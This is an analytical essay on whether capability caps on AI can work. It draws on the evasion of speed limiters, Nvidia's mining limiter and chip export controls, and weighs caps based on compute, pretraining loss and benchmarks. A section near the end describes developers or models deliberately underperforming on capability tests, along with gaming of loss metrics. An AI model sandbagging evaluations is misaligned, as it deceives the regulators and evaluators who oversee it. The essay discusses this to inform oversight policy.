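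When the Dutch Labour Party contacted 96 registered moped dealers, 74 agreed without hesitation to make a moped faster (DutchNews, *Moped dealers should be charged over souped-up scooters*, 2016). The party wanted to make such alterations a crime. One of its MPs claimed that 80 percent of mopeds in Amsterdam could exceed their limit. That figure came from a campaigner, but it isn't absurd, since light mopeds there averaged 31 km/h in measurements from 2012 to 2014.

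The motor of an ordinary European e-bike must stop helping at 25 km/h. Fewer owners seem to tamper with these bikes. Velomotion (2023), a cycling site, reports an expert estimate of 5 to 10 percent for Germany, and the Czech Transport Research Centre's *Users of modified pedelecs* found about 10 percent. Some riders may not admit to tampering, and it is probably becoming more common. In BIKE Magazin's *The Need for Speed*, an expert witness says Germans bought 265,000 tuning kits in 2022, five times as many as in 2018.

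The Czech riders with altered bikes also took more risks and had more crashes. As with the British drivers who overrode speed assistance, those who evaded the cap were often the ones who most needed it.

Police figures are a poor guide to how common tampering is among e-bikes in general, because police tend to stop bikes that already look suspicious. In Nicosia, officers checked 29 e-bikes in December 2025 and took 21 away for examination, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed, police warn* (2026).

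### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, once built a cap into its own products. In 2021 gamers struggled to buy its graphics cards, partly because other people wanted them for mining Ethereum, which means earning cryptocurrency by doing a repetitive calculation. Nvidia designed new cards to do that calculation at about half speed. It also had a commercial motive, because it sold special cards for miners, as Harmer (2022) notes in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*.

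Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining first appeared on one graphics card model in February 2021. Nvidia soon disabled it by accident, by releasing a driver (the software that runs the card) without the limit. It then put an improved version on most of its range. By August NiceHash, a mining software company, had found a way to restore 70 percent of full mining speed, and in May 2022 it restored full speed on nearly every card, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Within weeks it had also restored about 90 percent of full speed on the two remaining models.

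Miners also used substitution, running a program that mined a second cryptocurrency with the 30 percent of the card that Nvidia's limiter left idle (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*).

The improved limiter therefore held fully for only a few months, and partly for about a year. Even the partial limit had some effect, because a miner at 70 percent speed earned less from each card. By the time the limiter was fully bypassed, Ethereum was expected to stop using mining soon, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

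Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips could one day help to verify a treaty. The mining limiter is a discouraging precedent, since outsiders got around it even though Nvidia controlled the chip and its drivers. But the limiter was a modest measure for a consumer product, and inspectors could watch chips in a data centre far more closely than anyone watched miners' graphics cards.

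### False labels and the 280 PS agreement

In much of the United States, an e-bike with a throttle may go no faster than 20 mph under power. Streetsblog USA's *Scofflaw Manufacturers Could Be the Downfall of E-Bikes* (2025) argues that manufacturers sell much faster machines as e-bikes, so riders can exceed the limit without tampering with anything. Its example is a Segway with a 3,000-watt motor and a top speed of 35 mph, which is closer to a small motorcycle than an e-bike.

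From 1989, Japan's car makers kept to an agreement not to advertise any car built for the home market at more than 280 PS (metric horsepower), or 276 hp. They wanted to avoid a horsepower race in a country where the highest speed limit was 62 mph, according to a Car and Driver article quoted in The Autopian's *It Might Be Time for a Gentleman’s Agreement*. A 2004 post on an owners' forum, *Gentleman's agreement removed*, adds that the agreement was supposed to last only three years, and that the most powerful car then on sale made exactly 280 PS. If so, the limit didn't restrict any car already on the market.

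Japanese engines kept getting stronger, but the official figures stopped at 280 PS (276 hp). The enthusiast site Garage Dreams reports in *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* that Nissan's R34 Skyline GT-R, officially a 276 hp car, produced about 330 to 340 hp on test benches, roughly 20 percent more than Nissan declared. The agreement covered only advertised power, and the makers had little reason to report one another because they were all understating their own power.

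The Japanese carmakers' agreement to limit engine power ended in 2004, when foreign rivals were already openly selling more powerful cars. In July, Itaru Koeda of the Japanese makers' association called for its abolition, saying the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. He presumably meant power, since the link between speed and deaths is strong. That October, Honda (2004) announced a 300-horsepower version of its Legend saloon. Other makers soon published higher figures too, according to Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained*. Some of the published increase was probably power the cars already had.

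### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules limit who may buy the chips without a licence, not how powerful the chips may be. But for Chinese labs the rules work much like a cap on training compute, and the labs and their suppliers have had four years to look for ways round them.

The first rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The speed of this exchange matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia slowed the connections on its two best chips, the A100 and H100, to 400 gigabytes a second or less and left their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which CSIS's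 *Where the Chips Fall* lists under "legal circumvention".

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the next year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which startled Washington in early 2025, largely on chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell it (IFP, *The H20 Problem*).

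In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed from its criteria, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. It relied instead on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a maker can't lower the score by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format. The A100 scores about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800. Any data centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed an export licence to go to China, and officials would normally refuse it.

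An obvious way around that limit was to buy more, smaller chips. The department therefore added a second test, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. A chip that scored 1,600 or more also needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92, according to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023). Suppose a maker splits a 750 mm² chip with a score of 6,000 into three chips of 250 mm² that score 2,000 each. Each scores well below 4,800 but still has a density of 8, so it needs a licence too. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, confirms that the density test was meant to prevent this workaround.

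Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. Its score is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. But Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. Reinforcement learning also depends on running models, because the model attempts each task many times, so the controls left a valuable ability uncapped. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

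The A800, H800 and H20 together account for about four-fifths of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count of China's legal chip imports. The US took a year to respond to the A800 and H800, and about a year and a half to respond to the H20. It has also loosened its limits since January 2026 by considering exports of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

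### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chips above the limits reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

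ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated about 140,000 for 2024 alone. These figures agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both later estimates borrow from the CNAS model. Customs records offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

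The largest alleged case of evasion involves servers worth $2.5 billion from the American company Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, accusing them of using fake equipment to fool an American inspector (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These allegations remain largely unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Once a chip reaches China, its owner can sell it openly because China doesn't ban the trade.

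Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk thinks this was their largest source of computing power:

| Source of China's computing power | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

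The 2023 US export rule already contained a provision against companies that set up servers in other countries to train AI for restricted customers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). But in May 2025 the government announced that it wouldn't enforce a broader worldwide licensing rule, and Chinese companies may then have bought top chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department responded a year later by stating in guidance that these sales had needed a licence since 2023.

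A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations if each sustained 4 × 10^14 a second. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips over connected sites (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

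Exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Companies could exploit this exemption by misreporting what their chips are for, because chips that choose videos for a social media app can often train a language model too.

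### What the limits did to Chinese labs

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, July 2026) described major Chinese advances that were putting pressure on American companies. People who think export limits are futile can cite those advances and DeepSeek. But the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours strict controls, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of limited access to computing power. Both points can be true, since Chinese labs might have advanced even faster with all the chips they wanted, though there is no comparison group to show how much faster.

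The most direct evidence that Chinese labs depend on rented chips comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, usually leaves six months between major models but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its rented chips entirely. This forecast casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that delays over long-distance connections make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, and supports a reader's reply that distance shouldn't matter much for training.

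Chinese labs have also used substitution through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's ability without the computing power that went into it. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this. Z.AI, a Chinese lab, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters (weights) in November but missed the date, partly because of these new safeguards. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Z.AI has since released a model a quarter of that size, and says a new design lets it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

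Developers could evade a cap on training compute in the same two ways, through distillation and better design. A cap on pretraining loss would also leave reinforcement learning uncapped.

### Why some caps hold

Ontario's 105 km/h truck limiters were fairly effective, despite some tampering. Officers can charge a driver for having a limiter set too high without catching the truck speeding. Drivers also gain little by cheating, since driving at 115 km/h instead of 105 saves about 9 percent of driving time. By contrast, an Ethereum miner who defeated Nvidia's limiter could roughly double a card's output by downloading software, and nobody inspected the cards.

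A cap is also harder to evade if the capped quantity is hard to fake. Anyone with a tape measure can check that a Japanese kei car is no longer than 3.4 metres, but checking a Skyline's power took a test bench, which the agreement on advertised power didn't require. A cap can be evaded even when the reported figures are accurate. Nvidia had no need to lie about the H20's TPP, because it could design a useful chip with a low score. The density test was a better rule than the old limit on connection speed because it closed off an easy alternative in advance.

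Regulators have fewer companies to watch when only a few can make the restricted product. The US and its allies restrict both advanced chips and the machines that make them, and very few companies can build those machines. The limits on machines seem to have worked better than the limits on chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, according to IFP, Huawei got more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by ordering through shell companies, so TSMC didn't know who the real customer was.

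## Can AI capability be measured well enough to cap it?

No single number describes what an AI model can do, so a law that caps AI capability has to use a substitute measure. The main candidates are training compute, pretraining loss, an index that combines many tests, and tests for specific dangerous abilities.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can estimate it from the chips a lab used and how long they ran. But a fixed limit on compute weakens every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of C operations lets a developer build a model that would have taken

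C × gᵗ

operations when the limit began.

Scher and colleagues estimate that g, the factor by which training efficiency grows each year, is about three. Suppose a government caps training at 10^26 operations in January 2027. By January 2029, a developer who obeys the cap can train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 operations in January 2027, and by January 2031 one that would have taken 81 × 10^26. To keep capability at its 2027 level, the government would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 2031.

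It would also need to know how fast methods are improving. A factor of three describes past trends, mostly from before AI did much of the research. If AI's help doubled the pace, g would be nine. A government that had planned its cuts around three would then allow nine times too much compute by January 2029. The cap might slow the improvement, since researchers test new methods on large training runs, but nobody knows by how much.

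Outsiders have also misjudged how much compute the leading models use. On 30 November Sacks put the figure at about 10^27 operations. Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A cap at 10^26 would have allowed all of those models. If McCandlish's figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the definition in California's law does, they are also too small to count as frontier models under that law.

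### Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem. When a better method lets a developer train a stronger model with the same compute, the loss falls, so a limit on loss accounts for the improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

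On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats a language model as a compressor. Predictable text takes less space to store, and a token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Better prediction is therefore better compression, and Pachocki thinks most surprising new abilities come from it.

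OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. When the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the model is in effect choosing between two equally likely tokens. He says he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

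He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that now read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He leaves the choice of number and milestone to the industry. Altman and Brockman's call for evolving limits, published eight days later, suggests the same measure.

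### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

Pachocki's figures for 13 models also gave outsiders their first good look at OpenAI's progress in pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

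The faster rate matters to anyone choosing a limit because it leaves little time to develop a better way of monitoring AI. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one.

The acceleration may be partly a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused computing power at once. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives this explanation some support, because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and its acceleration since then is less clear than OpenAI's. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

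Two broader measures of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll describes a possible reason that three METR researchers suggested on 5 December. They hypothesize that models may also differ in how well they use extra tokens when working on a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. If they are right, a limit on loss would cover only one of the two ways in which models have been improving.

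### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he raises three objections to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's public scores for the same models are similar:

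| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss. The gap in their scores comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

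Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss must be fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable. A cap needs an upper bound, because it has to guarantee that a model is not too capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.2 nevertheless scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

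Kaplan's second objection is that a lab near the cap could game the measure to make its loss look higher than it is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could otherwise be as capable as you like. A lab could do the same on a smaller scale by making its model give a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ to a token that appears once in every thousand. That token alone would add 100/1,000, or 0.1, to the average loss, which would hide about eight months of progress at the 2026 rate.

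An auditor who looked at the loss for each token would spot something that crude, but Ivanov suspects there are subtler versions. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures, unless a lab sabotages its model's performance on the test data. A cap would give labs a reason to do that, though Kaplan thinks scrutiny from regulators might deter them.

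The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning. They might train smaller models and use it much more heavily, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating that the scorer misses, so using more of it gives a model more chances to learn bad habits. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use a pause in pretraining to look for better training methods.

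Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that if only finished models are capped, research continues, and a country that stole the results could end the slowdown overnight. He would rather cap the compute that labs use for research, or make them wait before using new models.

### How much would a cap on loss slow AI?

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He then fitted an equation of this form:

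index score = a − b × (pretraining loss) + c × (release date in years)

The yearly gain for models with equal loss, c, was 6.9 points on Epoch AI's index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at equal loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

Suppose a government wanted to delay a gain of 20 points, about the difference between GPT-4o and o3. At 13.3 points a year, the gain would take 1.5 years. With loss frozen, the rate would fall to 6.9 points a year and the gain would take 2.9 years, a delay of about 17 months. Using the ends of the confidence interval for c, the gain would take between 2.2 and 4.2 years with loss frozen.

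Ivanov thinks a cap on loss could achieve this much at most, assuming his results apply to the leading closed models, which he says is far from certain. The labs in his sample were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would put that effort into reinforcement learning and into giving models more time to work on each problem, so ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than it has. On the other hand, some open-weight developers train on the answers of stronger models, and they would have less to copy if a cap slowed those models too.

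Halving the pace is still a large effect and, if it lasted, would be a much bigger slowdown than Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. But a lab could still use its models in research as freely as before, and Ivanov's straight-line fit can't show what happens if AI then speeds up the search for better reinforcement learning methods.

### One score from many tests

Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. For the first, he suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would at least count the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models.

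The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, it assumes that a model of ability C gets the following score on a test of difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the results at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided there is enough overlap.

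The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a point at one end may not represent the same increase in ability as a point at the other. The scale can still be used to track a trend, but enforcing a cap means deciding whether a model is above or below a limit, and uncertainty in the scores makes that harder. By the end of July 2026, four models in Epoch AI's data had scores above 160 (GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5), but all four have 90 percent intervals that extend below 160. A developer whose model scored 161 could reasonably dispute a finding that the model had exceeded a limit of 160.

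These intervals are about six points wide, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate. A regulator could allow for this uncertainty by setting the limit lower, but would then block some models that are below the intended level.

Epoch AI also warns that developers can make their models look better than they are by optimising them for particular benchmarks. Under a cap, developers near the limit would instead want low scores. Anthropic's version of the index would be no easier to police. *Epoch AI*, a profile of the organisation's work, explains that this version relies mostly on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic's scores also aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

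METR's time horizon is an alternative with more natural units. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually with a 50 percent chance of success, by how long they take a skilled person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which the horizon doubles changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which amounts to nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. A forecaster can tolerate this error because the trend stays the same, but a cap set at, say, 100 hours could take effect nearly five months too early or too late.

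The problem is likely to get worse. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Few people have completed the longest tasks, and for some METR has no successful human attempt, so it has to estimate how long a person would take.

Tasks that call for judgement are also hard to score automatically. In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is reassuring about today's models, but a cap on AI that can automate research would depend on tests like this one, where the result is the opinion of a few experts.

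### Could a model fail a test on purpose?

Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what people fear. A regulator could forbid any model that can break into a well-defended network, help a novice make a biological weapon or evade the software that monitors it. But such tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Loss reflects general progress, including abilities that nobody tests for, but does not indicate in advance what those abilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said of Pachocki's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

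A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model breaks into a test network once, it can do so. If it fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, someone who made a thousand attempts could expect more than 50 break-ins. More tests would narrow the range, but each attempt at a long task costs time and money.

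A developer could make a model more likely to fail a test without falsifying anything, by giving it poor instructions, withholding useful tools or limiting its time to think. If METR's researchers are right that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, a model might score below the cap on a small token budget and exceed it when customers pay for a larger one. A cap would therefore have to specify the test conditions in some detail, and probably require testers to get the best performance they can from the model.

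The model itself might also underperform deliberately if it recognises a test and has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested or trained, and the main current methods of checking their alignment to get worse. Testers can make underperforming harder by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks, which often brings out an ability that ordinary instructions don't. They need access to the weights, and a sufficiently capable model might resist even this training.

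Loss is less exposed to this problem because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly instead of asking it to do something, and does so before reinforcement learning has taught it to pursue goals. The model is therefore much less likely to manipulate the number, although a lab still can.

### Who would check the number?

Each lab currently evaluates its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure loss on their own private code, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay, like Altman and Brockman's proposal, names no outside verifier. Kaplan wants independent testers and evaluators who work inside the labs, since outsiders can't otherwise examine an unreleased model.

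Even on the same text, two labs' figures might not be comparable, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would be unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, because an auditor can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

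Ivanov's study suggests what a common test might look like. He gathered web text, code and other material that appeared after all 19 models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. His main result changed little with the choice of material. This also weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only its recent focus on code. An auditor could test closed models the same way, using fresh text each time. Labs usually have to be stopped from training on the test, but under a cap on loss they would have little reason to do so, because it would bring them closer to the limit.

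The auditor would still need the pretrained model and proof that the lab hadn't swapped it for a weaker one. Hashes of the weights, like those in annawang's proposal for waiting periods, could prove this, as long as the auditor could see all the lab's training runs.

The public might never see the result. METR's recent study of Anthropic's progress was heavily redacted, and Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's losses showed its competitors more clearly where it stands. A regulator could let auditors report only whether a lab was over the limit, which would protect commercial secrets, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

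## How caps end

Caps tend to end because people have stopped obeying them or an industry has organised to get rid of them, and rarely because somebody has shown that they don't work. Some come back a few years later in another form, as happened in Britain within forty years of the 1896 Act.

### Britain's 20 mph limit

The Motor Car Act 1903 raised the speed limit for cars from 14 mph to 20 and introduced number plates, driving licences and an offence of reckless driving. Motorists disagreed about whether to accept any limit. Montagu, the MP who had dismissed Lawson's patents as worthless, led the Automobile Club's work on the bill, and the club's chairman called him a traitor for supporting a limit.

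Parliament meant the Act to last three years. In 1906 a majority of a royal commission recommended abolishing the speed limit, but Parliament kept renewing the Act along with other expiring laws. The limit stayed at 20 mph until the end of 1930.

Long before then, most drivers were ignoring the 20 mph limit. Cars had become much faster, yet even London's new Great West Road opened with that limit, according to *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits. Police hid beside the road to time passing cars. One peer complained in 1907 that they did this on open stretches instead of in villages, where people might be in danger. The Automobile Association began by sending out patrols to warn drivers about these speed traps.

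Herbert Morrison, the Labour transport minister, abolished the speed limit for cars in the Road Traffic Act 1930. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* quotes him as saying that not one member of the House of Lords obeyed it. His better argument was that any speed limit misleads drivers. A limit of 40 mph would imply that 40 was a reasonable speed, when even 10 could be dangerous if somebody came round a corner on the wrong side. Morrison preferred to prosecute people for driving dangerously, whatever their speed.

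Road deaths fell from 7,305 in 1930 to 6,691 in 1931, the first full year without the speed limit. In 1934 an MP suggested that this made a new limit pointless, but a junior transport minister replied that nobody could draw conclusions from the figures, according to Hansard (1934). The minister was right, because deaths had risen 9 percent in 1930, which implies about 6,700 in 1929, and the 1931 fall only returned them to that level. There were also 3 percent fewer vehicles in 1931 than in 1930.

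### A new limit for towns

The improvement didn't last. Commercial Motor notes that 7,343 people died on Britain's roads in 1934, when there were fewer than 2.5 million vehicles. About half of the dead were pedestrians, most of them killed in built-up areas.

The Road Traffic Act 1934 brought back a speed limit for cars, set at 30 mph, but only in built-up areas, which it defined by their street lighting. Oxford had already tried a limit, and in five months its police prosecuted 164 drivers for speeding but charged only two of them with reckless driving as well. An opponent of the limit concluded that the other 162 hadn't been dangerous. Oliver Stanley, by then transport minister, argued that speed could be dangerous even when the driver wasn't at fault. A child might run into the road, or a pedestrian might step out behind an umbrella. Stanley said that a driver at 20 or 30 mph had a chance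 of saving them from their own mistake, but that at 50 or 60 they would be killed.

Stanley also thought reasonable people would obey this limit because it left them free to choose their speed in open country. The 20 mph limit had applied everywhere, even on roads where drivers saw no reason for it.

The new limit took effect in March 1935, and deaths fell to 6,502 that year, 11 percent fewer than in 1934. But the Act had also introduced a compulsory driving test and pedestrian crossings, so the fall can't be attributed to the limit alone. The same comparison is impossible for the 1903 Act because national totals for road deaths go back only to 1926.

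Stanley hinted that the 30 mph limit might be temporary, until pedestrians learned to behave better, but Britain still has it. In December 1965, after a series of pile-ups in fog on the new motorways, the government began a four-month trial of a 70 mph limit on roads that previously had no limit. It extended the trial several times, found that accidents had fallen, and kept the limit.

### America's 55 mph limit

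America's national speed limit of 55 mph was also meant to be temporary. It was an ordinary speed limit, not a capability cap, but its repeal has produced better data than the repeal of any other speed rule, because the states raised their limits at different times.

Congress passed the law in 1974 to save petrol after the Arab oil embargo. *Social Preferences and Transport Policy* (Albalate, 2009) reports an expected saving of only 2.2 percent. The limit was due to expire on 30 June 1975. By then road deaths had fallen sharply, so Congress extended the limit indefinitely, and safety gradually replaced fuel as the main reason for keeping it.

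The federal government had no direct power to set speed limits, so it threatened to withhold highway money from states that didn't enforce the 55 mph limit. States had to report how many drivers exceeded it, and could lose money if more than half did. Many drivers sped anyway, and several states weakened their penalties. This worried Congress, which ordered a review by the Transportation Research Board in 1982. The review estimated that the limit had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in 1974 and was still preventing 2,000 to 4,000 a year in 1983.

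Opposition was strongest in thinly populated western states, where people drive long distances. Striking truckers demanded repeal in 1983, and a new lobby group, the National Motorists Association, existed mainly to campaign for repeal. In 1987, with petrol cheap again, Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and 40 states had done so by the end of 1988.

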